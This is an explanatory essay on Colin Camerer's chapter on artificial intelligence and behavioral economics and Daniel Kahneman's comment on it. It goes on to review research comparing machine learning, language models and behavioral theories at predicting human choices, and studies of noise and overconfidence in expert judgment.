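# Colin Camerer on artificial intelligence and behavioral economics, with Daniel Kahneman's comment

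## What Camerer proposed and what Kahneman replied

Behavioral economics studies natural limits on people's computation, willpower and self-interest, and what those limits mean for markets and policy. In an older, related line of research, psychologists have studied since the 1950s whether a simple formula predicts better than an expert. On September 13 and 14, 2017, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organization, held a conference on the economics of artificial intelligence, where Colin Camerer spoke about what AI and behavioral economics might do for each other. Camerer is an economist at the California Institute of Technology who runs experiments on bargaining, games and risk. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) commented on the talk. He was an emeritus professor at Princeton and had won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for bringing the psychology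 of judgment into the field.

Both texts appeared in May 2019 in the conference volume *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*. Camerer's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, is a full paper with references. Kahneman's reply, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, is three pages of lightly edited speech, so it would be unfair to expect it to be as carefully qualified as a paper.

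### Some terms

Machine learning uses data to find a rule for predicting an outcome, whereas older software needed a person to write the rule. A bank might give a program the records of 10,000 old loans and have it find a rule for predicting which borrowers will repay. The measured variables that the program may use, such as income or the number of missed payments, are called features. The bank fits the model to 7,000 of the loans (the training set) and checks its predictions on the 3,000 it held back (the test set).

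The check is there because of overfitting. With enough features, the program will notice that all four left-handed dentists in the training set repaid, and it will rate left-handed dentists as safe. That was an accident of those 7,000 loans, and it makes predictions about new borrowers worse. Regularization is a penalty on complexity that guards against this. Ordinary regression picks the weights β₁ … βₖ on the features that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. A common regularized version, LASSO, minimizes

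sum of squared errors + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₖ|)

so that a feature keeps a weight only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty costs. The larger λ is, the more weights drop to exactly zero, and left-handedness is likely to be among the first to go.

Bias and noise are two kinds of error in judgment. Bias is error that tends in one direction, as when loan officers underestimate self-employed applicants' chances of repaying by an average of ten percentage points. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same case, as when one officer reads the same file twice, a month apart, and puts the chances at 60% and then 80%.

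Camerer grants that AI is broader than machine learning, but he uses the terms interchangeably because all his examples concern prediction. Kahneman uses "AI" for anything a machine might one day do, so for much of the exchange they are discussing rather different things.

### Camerer's three ideas

Textbook economics explains a choice by prices, information and constraints. Behavioral economists have added variables such as reference points, social norms and limited attention. Camerer suggests adding still more, writing that "the more variables, the merrier." His first idea is to use machine learning to search through everything measurable, including where people look, how they move while choosing, their moods and their genes.

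Camerer's slides, *AI and behavioral economics* (2017), distinguished two uses for such a search. The first is to estimate a ceiling on how well behavior can be predicted. A simple theory assumes that a few features account for most of what can be predicted. If a model with a hundred features predicts the test set no better, the assumption was a good one, and if it predicts much better, the gap measures what the theory has missed. The second use is to discover features that no theory mentions but that turn out to predict behavior, which gives theorists something new to explain. Camerer's examples of the ceiling are games and gambles, where simple theories came close to it, and his example of discovery is a bargaining experiment. "Ceiling" is a slight overstatement, though, because better features or more data could raise the accuracy that a particular model has reached.

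Camerer's second suggestion is that some common errors of human judgment resemble the errors of machine learning done badly. He made a stronger claim in the conference draft, *Artificial intelligence and behavioral economics* (2017), writing that people think as if they were executing machine-learning algorithms and do a mediocre job of it. He dropped that sentence from the published chapter, which refers to "some aspects of everyday human judgment".

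Camerer defines overconfidence as too narrow a confidence interval around a prediction, and he compares it to overfitting in machine learning. Without regularization, a model fits its training set better with each added feature, but its accuracy on the test set eventually falls. Anyone who judged the model by its training score would grow more confident in it even as it got worse. Camerer hypothesizes that people do much the same. They gather details that all seem to fit a case, and don't foresee that their accuracy will drop on a new one. "We are born to overfit," he writes. He blames a dislike of throwing information away, and complains that he has never persuaded an admissions committee to compute statistical ratings, even just to filter out applicants who were certain to be rejected.

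The other error Camerer describes is a failure to learn from mistakes. He imagines an admissions director who believes that students who play music do well. She admits a drummer from a punk band, who drops out. She protects her belief by splitting music into drums and other instruments, when she could have given music less weight. A second director might respond to the same failure by splitting music into punk and everything else. Both think they have improved, but they now agree less about the next applicant, and disagreement between judges limits their average accuracy.

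Camerer's third idea is that AI can serve as "a bionic patch, or malware" for human limits. His example of a patch is the recommender system. He quotes Netflix's data scientists, who found that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds and 10 to 20 titles. Software that puts something watchable on the first two screens makes up for limited attention and half-formed preferences. His example of malware is personalized pricing, in which a firm infers what each customer would pay and charges accordingly. Camerer guesses that people will accept this if the products differ a little or if the firm can explain why the difference in price is fair. He expects habitual buyers to lose and savvy ones to gain, by behaving so that the algorithm classifies them as customers who won't pay much. This is the least developed of his ideas, and in the draft he counted it as half an idea because it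 was short.

Camerer calls all of these ideas "highly speculative", and none is a forecast with a date. He offers a research program, most explicitly for the second idea. Researchers would collect people's predictions, train a model on the same problem, then deliberately retrain it badly (for example, without correcting for overfitting) and see whether it errs as people do. In his slides, Camerer noted that machines have growing training sets and can play against themselves around the clock, while a person has only one lifetime of experience. He also noted that people accumulate culture, can do better in groups than their best member would alone, and carry knowledge from one domain to another, whereas the network inside AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, was no help with chess. He left open whether machines will match people in general, ending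 the slide with the question "Can ML do these too??"

### Kahneman on the first two ideas

Kahneman liked the first idea because of a weakness he saw in his own field. Psychologists, he said, count a theory as confirmed when its predictions are statistically significant, even if it explains very little of the variation in what people do, and they treat the rest as noise. Machine learning is good at examining that remainder, and he hoped it would become a source of hypotheses, though he wasn't sure the new signals would always be interesting. "Noise" here means whatever a theory leaves unexplained, which may include regular behavior that nobody has looked for. Later in his remarks, he uses the word for real scatter.

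Kahneman did "not fully agree" with Camerer's second idea. He granted that one can model some human overconfidence that way, but thought the processes in human judgment were quite different from those that produce overconfidence in software. He didn't say how they differed. He also broadened the idea, describing it as the view that human intelligence is a weak version of artificial intelligence, when Camerer had talked about certain errors in prediction.

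A real disagreement remains, and Camerer's research program would not settle it. Even if a badly trained model shows the same pattern of errors as people, people might make those errors for a different reason, such as trusting whichever details make the best story. The reason does not matter for forecasting human errors, but it matters for correcting them, because a penalty on complexity fixes an overfitted model and may do nothing for a person convinced by a good story.

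Camerer's slides listed only the first two ideas, and Kahneman did not mention the third, so his silence does not show that he agreed with it.

### "No magic there"

Kahneman then turned to a question that had come up throughout the previous day: would anything remain reserved for human beings? He saw no reason to set limits on what AI can do. His argument is short, and can be laid out like this:

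1. The brain is a computer. It is made of meat and it is very noisy, but it processes in parallel and is extraordinarily efficient.
2. There is "no magic there", so human abilities do not depend on anything beyond what such a computer does.
3. With sufficient data, machines will be able to do what this computer does.
4. It is therefore difficult to imagine that anything will remain that only humans can do.

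He also pointed out that deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, had taken off only eight years earlier and was moving faster than people had expected. He attributed its limitations to the field being at its very beginning, and said one had to imagine what it might be like in fifty years.

Whether the brain is literally a computer is disputed, but Kahneman could rely on the weaker premise that thinking is a physical process. If it is, then a physical system can think, because the brain already does. Anyone who believes machines face a permanent barrier would have to say where it comes from. The argument seems sound as a denial that such a barrier exists in principle.

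It gives much less support to expectations about the machines that engineers know how to build. Besides data, a human brain has a structure shaped by evolution and a body that lets it try things out. The argument for these machines therefore depends heavily on the third premise, and mostly on what "sufficient data" means. If "sufficient" means "however much it takes", the premise is nearly empty. If it means data that somebody could collect, the premise is an empirical claim that Kahneman does not defend. In Go, a program can generate a new game whenever it likes, and the rules determine who won. A board considering a merger has few comparable cases, finds out years later how they went, and never finds out what would have happened otherwise.

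Go is also Kahneman's only example of AI progressing faster than forecast. In the printed text, he says people expected AI to take ten years to win at Go, and it took less "by an order of magnitude". Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch*, a post with a rough transcript of his spoken remarks, has "eight months". This single case, memorable because the forecast was so wrong, shows that forecasters can be too cautious, but not that they usually are. It is enough to support his modest conclusion that setting limits was "premature" in 2017, but not a timetable, and Kahneman didn't offer one apart from a loose reference to fifty years.

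### Noise, feelings and wisdom

Another speaker had suggested that people would still do the evaluation, which means deciding how good an outcome is rather than how likely it is. Kahneman disagreed because human choices are noisy, and people often answer differently when shown the same choice twice. A program that observes someone's choices could learn the stable part of them and then choose for that person without the noise. He had in mind an old finding, reviewed in Camerer's chapter, about clinicians who make many predictions. A simple equation fitted to a clinician's judgments instead of to the outcomes, called a model of the judge, predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does. This doesn't require modern AI, and in Equitable Growth's transcript Kahneman says that such a program is possible "even without AI", which became "with AI" in the book.

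The arithmetic is simple. When people judge one case many times,

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose that appraisers value a house $10,000 too high on average, with a scatter of $30,000. In thousands of dollars, their average squared error is 100 + 900 = 1,000. A formula that always comes out $20,000 too high has an error of 400, so it does better than the appraisers even though its bias is twice theirs. A formula that always comes out $35,000 too high has an error of 1,225 and does worse.

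Kahneman therefore advised replacing people with algorithms "whenever possible", even when the algorithm is not very good, and otherwise making people imitate an algorithm by following a disciplined procedure. The case of the appraisers shows that this advice can be right, depending on the numbers. He went further and said that most human error is noise, not bias. The evidence from the clinicians can't establish that, because a model of the judge may do better than the judge as soon as there is some noise to remove, however large the remaining bias.

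The step from prediction to evaluation is even shakier. A clinician's prediction can be checked against an outcome, but there is no agreed outcome for judging someone's choice of job. A program that learns from past choices will copy whatever is consistent in them, including mistakes such as never saving money. Some of the scatter in people's choices may also reflect good reasons that the program cannot observe, and Camerer reports evidence that part of what these equations discard is reliable information.

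Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had said the day before that humans would always prefer emotional contact with other humans. Kahneman thought this was probably wrong, because people are easily moved by an expressive face, especially a baby-shaped one, and robots will have such faces. He said that AI already read faces better than people do, and he could imagine many old people preferring a friendly robot with a name and a personality to being looked after by their children. The robot would not need to feel anything for people to respond this way. But being moved by a robot's face is different from wanting its company for years, which is what LeCun had doubted.

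Kahneman ended his comment with a novelist who was planning a love triangle between two humans and a robot, and who had asked him how the robot would differ from the humans. Kahneman told him that it would be better at statistical reasoning, less enamored of stories, more emotionally intelligent, and wiser. He defined wisdom as broad framing, or not taking too narrow a view. He assumed, without arguing for it, that a robot which has "learned enough" would be wise in this sense, but a skeptic would question whether training gives a machine a broad view.

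### His other statements on AI

Kahneman was best known for distinguishing fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2). He did not use the distinction in his 2017 comment, but he had applied it to AI that January. According to Leaf's *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* (2017), Kahneman told a small gathering that Go was "a game of intuition" and that AI seemed to be mimicking the intuitive skills of System 1. He expected that software would soon help executives judge mergers.

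Three years later, in January 2020, Kahneman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that deep learning matches patterns and anticipates what will happen but has no System 2. He said it could not reason, grasp causality or represent meaning. Translation programs did a very good job, in his view, but did not know what they were talking about, and to know that they would need perception, some contact with the world. He thought the psychologist Gary Marcus had a point in saying that children learn from two or three examples where machines need a million. He considered general intelligence very far off and called predictions about the next thirty years "silly".

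This is compatible with the 2017 conclusion but casts doubt on one of its premises. Kahneman told Fridman that what deep learning could accomplish would be limited "until that is solved", so he regarded the gaps as unsolved problems rather than permanent barriers. But if a machine has no grasp of causality or meaning, more data of the same kind won't obviously supply it, so "sufficient data" may not be enough. He also weakened his own example by saying that Go is endlessly complicated but very constrained, while the real world has far fewer constraints and many more surprises.

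He was as bold as before about narrower tasks. He said in the same conversation that once a machine is advanced enough to really help a person, the person will be superfluous "within a fairly short time". His model was chess, where teams of humans and machines had once seemed unbeatable but the best programs no longer needed the humans. He did notice an obstacle to replacing people "whenever possible". People didn't want to trust systems that predicted parole violations better than judges could, because the systems could not explain their reasoning.

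In December 2020 Kahneman gave a short talk called "System 1 is not non-symbolic" at *AI DEBATE 2* (2020), an online event. According to *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (gigasquid, 2020), a viewer's account, he said that human System 1 covers much more than the version AI researchers had borrowed. That tempers the comparison he had drawn after AlphaGo. By August 2021 he had returned to the question of principle, saying on CERN's podcast *Fast and slow AI* that he found it difficult to imagine anything in the domain of intelligence "at which humans are essential".

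In Bloomberg Línea's *AI Will One Day Make Better Decisions than CEOs* (2022), an interview published a year later, he said that AI would soon be better than people "because it learns faster". This fits awkwardly with the child who needs only two or three examples. A remark he had made to Fridman about self-driving cars may reconcile the two. He said that whatever one vehicle learns becomes available to the whole system. A machine can need far more examples than a child and still learn sooner if it collects them from many places at once. That would work for driving, but less well for rare decisions, including many that chief executives face.

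Kahneman made all of these statements before ChatGPT introduced the general public to large language models (LLMs) in November 2022. These models are trained on very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language when a user asks, for example, what a clause in a lease means. Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, described them in Kahneman's terms, as fast by default, and reported that the newer ones showed more complex reasoning on tests designed to trick people. Less than four years after Kahneman told Fridman that deep learning could not reason, LLMs had begun to overcome that limitation.

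## Prediction tests: machine learning against theories of human choice

Researchers can test Camerer's first idea on recorded choices. They fit a theory and a flexible model to the same training set, then compare how well each predicts the choices in the test set. A theory usually has a few parameters with a plain meaning, such as how much people dislike risk, whereas a flexible model can use any pattern in the features.

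### Camerer's three cases

Camerer's first case is a bargaining experiment he ran with two colleagues. Two players had ten seconds to divide a sum of $1 to $6, and only one of them knew the amount. They bargained by moving cursors along a number line. Game theory predicts a rate of disagreement for each sum, regardless of how the players move their cursors. The software recorded the cursor positions every 25 milliseconds, which provided features such as the gap between the cursors and the size of the last concession. On the test set, cursor movements predicted disagreement about as well as the sum did, and the two together predicted it substantially better.

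How surprising this is depends on how many seconds of cursor movement the model used, which Camerer doesn't say. A signal after three seconds would be a discovery, but two cursors that are far apart after nine seconds are practically a disagreement already.

The second case, by Peysakhovich and Naecker (2017), concerns gambles. Each of 315 people gave ten usable answers about how much they would pay for a gamble with two possible prizes and some chance of getting nothing. The machine-learning models used 175 features, made up of the prizes and probabilities along with their squares and combinations. Peysakhovich and Naecker compared these models with a two-parameter version of prospect theory, the theory Kahneman developed with Amos Tversky. In this version, the value of money doesn't rise in proportion to the amount, and people weight probabilities unevenly, for example by treating a 1%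 chance as if it were larger. Prospect theory and the models with 175 features had almost exactly the same error on the test set.

In the third case, Fudenberg and Liang (2017) had people play 200 games with randomly drawn payoffs. In these 3×3 games, each player picks one of three options, and the two picks determine the payoffs. The theory tested was cognitive hierarchy, which Camerer developed with Ho and Chong. It assumes that some players ignore what their opponent might do, others respond to those players, and others respond to a mix of all players who think fewer steps ahead than they do. The machine-learning model used features such as whether an option's payoff is ever the worst available.

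Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, a review of this literature, explains how to put such results on a common scale, called completeness:

completeness = (error of baseline − error of theory) / (error of baseline − lowest possible error)

The baseline in the 3×3 games was random guessing, which is wrong two times in three. For cognitive hierarchy, the formula gives (0.6667 − 0.3159) / (0.6667 − 0.2869) = 0.3508 / 0.3798, or 92%.

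| Prediction method | Error rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.6667 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.4722 | 51% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 0.3159 | 92% |
| Machine learning | 0.2984 | 97% |
| Best possible | 0.2869 | 100% |

Nash equilibrium is the textbook theory, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. Camerer's table swaps the two end values, which makes random guessing look perfect. The "best possible" row is based on people's actual choices. Someone who knew in advance how often people picked each option would still be wrong 29% of the time, because people facing the same game choose differently.

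### What a tie is worth

Camerer wrote that when a long list of features predicts better than a theory, the result sets "a plausible upper bound" on how much predictability is left to understand. The gap in accuracy is closer to a lower bound, because it would grow if more data or a better algorithm improved the predictions made from the features.

This matters most for the gambles. The training set was 70% of 3,150 answers, or about 2,200, which is few for 175 features. A regularity that would be obvious in 200,000 answers might not show up. Camerer also noted that sums of prizes and their squares cannot exactly reproduce the curves in prospect theory, so the model was flexible only in some ways. Liang likewise warns that, despite such ties, machine learning might win with more data. The 3×3 games provide a more reliable test, because their benchmark does not depend on the quality of the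 algorithm. But that benchmark requires many people to face exactly the same problem, which seldom happens outside a laboratory.

A theory can also tie with machine learning because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. To check for this, researchers invent many arbitrary patterns of choice and measure how badly the theory fits them compared with a crude baseline. The resulting score, called restrictiveness, is 0 for a theory that can fit every invented pattern and 1 for a theory that does no better than the baseline. Liang reports that a popular version of prospect theory scores only 0.28 on gambles with two outcomes, so its good fit there is weak evidence that its structure is right.

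The two-parameter version of prospect theory does better. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) compared it with several AI methods, including one in which an LLM predicted what people would consider a fair price for a gamble. Prospect theory came close to the AI methods in completeness while ruling out substantially more of the invented patterns. Among the AI methods, an LLM that answered directly and an LLM agent that wrote and ran code were almost equally complete, but the agent could fit many more of the invented patterns, a difference that accuracy on real data alone would not have revealed.

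### Larger experiments

In 2025, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues published a much larger test in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They generated 2,416 games in which each player has two options, and 4,673 people played 20 games each, making 93,460 decisions. Players met a new opponent in every game and got no feedback until the end, so the data reflect first impressions rather than learning.

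Nash equilibrium reached 22% completeness. A theory that combined one step of strategic thinking with risk aversion and noisy choice reached 82%, using the same parameters for every game. When a neural network set the parameters separately for each game, completeness rose to 97%.

The most important of these parameters governs noise. The probability of choosing option A over option B is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × d))

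where d is A's advantage in expected value, after allowing for risk aversion, and η measures how reliably people respond to that advantage. Suppose that d is 2. If η is 1, 88% of people choose A. If η is 0.2, only 60% do. The older theories used one η throughout, as if every game were equally hard to work out, and much of what they missed was that some games are harder than others.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those for the 3×3 games. Zhu and colleagues used a neural network's accuracy as their 100%, so a better network would lower every figure.

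Older theories of risky choice have also done worse on larger datasets. Liang lists Peterson and colleagues (2021), who studied choices between pairs of gambles, among the cases in which existing theories predicted far less accurately than machine learning. Peterson and colleagues still used prospect theory, but had a neural network learn its two curves, for money and for probability, from the data. This version predicted better than prospect theory with the usual formulas for probability.

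Such mixtures have done well elsewhere. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes a competition to predict choices between gambles, including choices after feedback and gambles with unknown probabilities. The seven entries that combined machine learning with behavioral theory all gave the algorithm both psychological insights and an existing theory's predictions as features. That theory was usually BEAST, which treats a choice as the outcome of partly biased mental sampling, or a relative of it. According to *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), hybrids built on BEAST have achieved the best results on the largest datasets available.

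Liang gives an idea of how much the theory contributes. In a 2017 study by Plonsky and colleagues, an algorithm that received only the prizes and probabilities did poorly. Adding simple summaries, such as the difference in expected value, cut its squared error by over 70%, and adding 13 features from psychology cut the remaining error by 37%. With unlimited data, an algorithm could have learned all of these summaries and features. With the data researchers had, adding variables ("the more variables, the merrier") helped mainly when psychologists had chosen them.

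### Language models as predictors

Each of these models learned one kind of task, but an LLM can attempt any experiment described in words. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, an LLM further trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did, and it still worked when the researchers changed the cover story, the structure of the task or the whole domain.

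Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur predicts behavior without explaining it. A serious theory of memory rules out certain results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, could learn to reproduce that false result as readily as the true one. The objection is again that the model is not restrictive enough.

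Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, added an experimental objection. They gave other LLMs a standard test of how people learn from rewards, with a description of how the test works but no special training on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. A close fit is therefore poor evidence that Centaur works the way people do, though this doesn't matter to anyone who only wants the predictions.

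GPT-4 has done well at predicting the results of whole experiments. In a test on 70 survey experiments in the United States, it simulated how a representative sample would answer under each condition, and its predicted effects were the differences between conditions. Across 469 effects, it was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. It remained highly accurate on studies that were not yet public when its training data ended, so memorization alone can't explain its accuracy. But it systematically overestimated the size of the effects, so it is more useful for choosing between interventions than for estimating how large an effect one will have.

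Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, used an LLM to describe people as well as predict them. They told it, for example, that it was a player with altruism 2 out of 5 and risk aversion 4 out of 5, and had it play ten roles in classic economic games. Then they looked for the profiles that best matched 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough for a close match. With five levels for each of these three traits, there are only 125 types of player. A profile fitted to someone's play in some games also predicted that person's play in a game the researchers had left out of the fitting.

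The three numbers compress a remarkable amount, though much of the information comes from the LLM. It was presumably trained on a great deal of text about these famous games, so the numbers only need to describe how one player differs from another. Jackson and colleagues caution that a good fit does not establish what motivates people.

### LLMs as stand-ins for people

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* against running some experiments on LLMs instead of people. They took 30 short moral scenarios on which people's and LLMs' ratings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, and changed a few words in each. In one, where a person cuts off a village elder's beard, they changed "to shame him" to "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48 on a scale from −4 to 4, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI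 model, only went from −3.90 to −3.82. Across the reworded scenarios, the correlations between people and LLMs fell to between about 0.5 and 0.6. Centaur did no better than the model it was built on.

Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, call this pessimism "a myopic mistake", arguing that researchers fix such flaws within months or years. They treat the list of flaws as a to-do list. They also misreport the finding. The LLMs were less sensitive than people to small changes in wording, but Henning and Camerer write that they were more sensitive. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25.

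Henning and Camerer are probably right that newer models will notice when "shaming" is replaced with "shaving". To show how fast the debate moves, they cite a June 2025 warning by Gao and colleagues against using LLMs as human surrogates. Within three months, Manning and Horton had shown that prompts guided by theory gave very good predictions in the same games and in a large set of new ones. But Schröder and colleagues also recommend checking LLMs against human answers in every new application. Better models still need that check, because nobody can tell which prompt is right without human data.

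Another difficulty is that LLMs can trade differently from people, as Camerer's own market experiment shows. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had people and LLMs trade an asset that paid 0.4 or 1 each period with equal probability, while cash earned 5% interest. The asset's fundamental value was 14 (the average payment of 0.7 divided by 0.05), and traders could redeem it for that amount at the end. Human markets tend to produce bubbles, with prices around three times the fundamental value, and then crash. Markets made up of copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o typically stayed within one unit of 14, while human prices, averaged over 19 markets, were typically off by about 21.

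The exceptions were GPT-3.5, the oldest of the six LLMs, which strayed furthest from 14, and Grok-2, which produced a small bubble and crash. One of three markets that mixed all six models also had a bubble. So the two models that traded most sensibly were among the worst imitations of people, and progress in AI will not necessarily make LLMs better stand-ins. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, found something similar in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where leading LLMs beat computer opponents more often than people did because they tracked the opponent's habits in more depth.

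The evidence on bubbles is unsettled. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that in LLM markets with the same fundamental value, average prices rose above that value early on and then fell back, much as in human markets.

In 2025, Henning and colleagues concluded that nobody should use LLM markets to mimic human data or even to pilot experiments. A year later, Henning and Camerer recommended LLMs for rapid piloting, once researchers have tuned the prompts to make the models behave more like people. This plan is reasonable, but a prompt tuned until it produces a human-looking bubble has been fitted to a training set. Researchers would need to test whether the same prompt also predicts human prices in a market not used for tuning.

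### Did machine learning produce new hypotheses?

Kahneman had hoped that machine learning would find regularities where psychologists saw only noise, and it has found some. Liang describes how she and Fudenberg picked out the games in which an algorithm predicted people's choices correctly and the leading theory did not. The players in those games were avoiding risk, which the theory did not allow for. Once Liang and Fudenberg added risk aversion, the theory predicted as well as the algorithm, and it also predicted choices well in new games.

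Zhu and colleagues also turned their neural network's estimates of noise into an index of how hard a game is. They used LASSO to find the properties of a game that make people's choices noisier, including the number of steps of reasoning it takes to find the equilibrium and how awkward the trade-offs between the options are. Then they tested the index on 500 new games with new players. People took longer over the games it rated harder and were less sure of their choices. The correlations were 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for only 5 or 6% of the variation in either, but anyone can calculate it from the payoffs without a neural network.

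Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), whose work Liang also describes, trained an algorithm to predict from a defendant's mugshot whether a judge would order detention before trial. A second program generated faces that changed gradually from a low to a high predicted chance of detention, and people described what was changing. Defendants who looked well-groomed or "heavy-faced" were more likely to go free.

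Kahneman had doubted whether the new signals would always be interesting, and the results are mixed. Risk aversion was an old idea that one theory had left out, and it is not very surprising that hard games take longer. But few theorists would have thought of heavy faces. In all three cases, people had to recognize the pattern and name it. Wang and colleagues have automated part of that step by having an LLM write and revise short, readable programs that predict how people play rock-paper-scissors. They warn that a program may predict well without describing what causes the behavior.

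### Causes and new settings

The same warning applies to every result in these tests, because accuracy on held-out data does not show what causes an outcome. A wide gap between two cursors predicts that a negotiation will fail, but a mediator who pushed the cursors together might achieve nothing if the gap only reflects how stubborn the players are. The morphed faces show which features change the algorithm's prediction, but finding out whether those features also sway a judge would require another experiment.

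An ordinary test set also doesn't show how a model will do in a new setting, because it comes from the same source as the training set. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted models to the prices that some groups of people put on gambles, then used them to predict the prices given by other groups. The machine-learning algorithms were usually slightly better than the economic theories within a single group, but less reliable across groups. The researchers divided each model's error in predicting a new group's prices by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted directly to that group. For prospect theory, 90% of these ratios were between 1.02 and 2.62. For a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, 90% were between 1.02 and 6.42.

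The algorithms did worse because the gambles were new, not because the algorithms had learned the quirks of particular people. When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had seen the same gambles, the difference between theories and algorithms almost disappeared. They tested one type of decision and two fairly simple algorithms, so the result may not hold for LLMs. But it suggests that an insurer could rely on a flexible model to predict how new customers will choose among its existing policies, and would do better with a theory when pricing a policy unlike any it has sold before.

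## Judgment studies: overfitting, noise and help from algorithms

Camerer's overfitting hypothesis and Kahneman's advice to replace people with algorithms both rest on a literature that began with Paul Meehl, a practicing clinician. In 1954 Meehl collected every study he could find that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a simple formula. Camerer writes that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all 22. Meehl had originally counted one study in the clinicians' favor, but Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, explain that the study's statistics were inflated and the result was really a tie.

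The formulas needed surprisingly little information. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, an equation predicted students' college grades from an aptitude test and their high school record. Counselors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

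Camerer adds that a later review of 117 studies found only six in which clinicians were more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl describe the same review as covering 136 studies, with 64 clear wins for the formula, 64 near-ties and eight wins for clinicians. A clear win meant a difference about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. "Only six" therefore makes the result sound more lopsided than it was. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Still, Grove and Meehl reasonably reply that formulas usually cost less and that clinicians had extra information in most of the studies.

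In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes offers a possible reason that extra information helps so little. He argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' coded features did predict survival.

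### Are people born to overfit?

Camerer's explanation is that people use too much of what they see. His main evidence is a 1965 study by Oskamp, in which eight clinical psychologists and 24 students read about a real person in four stages, beginning with three sentences and ending with about five pages. After each stage they answered 25 questions about the person's personality, each with five options, so guessing would score 20%. Their accuracy went from 26% to 28%, a difference that could easily be chance, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. The psychologists were no more accurate than the students.

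So the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 7 points to 25. Camerer compares this to the growing gap between training and test accuracy in an overfitted model, but the resemblance is only partial. The model eventually gets worse on new cases, while Oskamp's readers stayed equally inaccurate. The model also has a training score because its training set contains the right answers. The readers had only one case and no answers to check against, so in place of a training score they presumably relied on a feeling that the details fitted together.

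That brings Camerer's explanation close to one Kahneman might have given. Kahneman never named the processes he thought made human overconfidence different, but he called people "enamored with stories". One could test the two accounts against each other by giving readers details that clash. In ordinary regression, adding a feature, however odd, never worsens the fit to the training set. Clashing details should therefore raise confidence or leave it unchanged if confidence works like a training score, but lower it if confidence comes from having a good story.

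The admissions director who invents a new category after each failed student is a better match for machine learning, because she does get feedback. How much it matters that two directors disagree depends on r, the correlation between their ratings. Their highest possible average correlation with any outcome is

√((1 + r) / 2)

If r falls from 0.62 to 0.28, this limit falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Real admissions ratings seem to fall far below both limits, so this kind of disagreement is probably not their main problem.

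Camerer also draws on Kahneman's work with Dan Lovallo on the "outside view". To estimate when a book will be finished, an author taking the inside view thinks through its chapters, while one taking the outside view asks how long similar books took and ignores nearly everything else about this one. Camerer regards the outside view as regularization, since it gives most features a weight of zero. Regularization describes it well, but the example doesn't favor Camerer's account over Kahneman's, because the chapters also make a better story than the statistics do.

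Camerer proposed impairing machine learning on purpose and comparing its errors with people's, but nobody seems to have published such a test. *Training Humans and Machines* (2018) draws a related parallel between overfitting and overlearning, in which people practice a skill until it is automatic and then make mistakes when the task changes slightly. This parallel concerns practiced skills rather than overconfident predictions.

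It is also unclear whether people generally prefer models that are too complex. One of Camerer's own examples suggests the opposite. He suspects that economists who interview job candidates in hotel suites think they are probing the depth of someone's research, when they are mostly asking themselves "Do they belong in my tribe?" Such interviewers collect a lot of information but use very little of it, so their model is too simple, and it is built on the wrong feature.

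### How much of the error is noise?

Kahneman proposed instead that most human error is noise. A formula removes noise, and averaging people's judgments reduces it. The house appraisers in the earlier example had an average squared error of 1,000 (bias² of 100 plus noise² of 900), compared with 400 for the noise-free formula. Averaging nine independent appraisals divides noise² by nine, so the error falls to 100 + 100 = 200, half that of the formula. Averaging keeps human appraisers, but a bank would have to pay nine of them, and the bias would remain.

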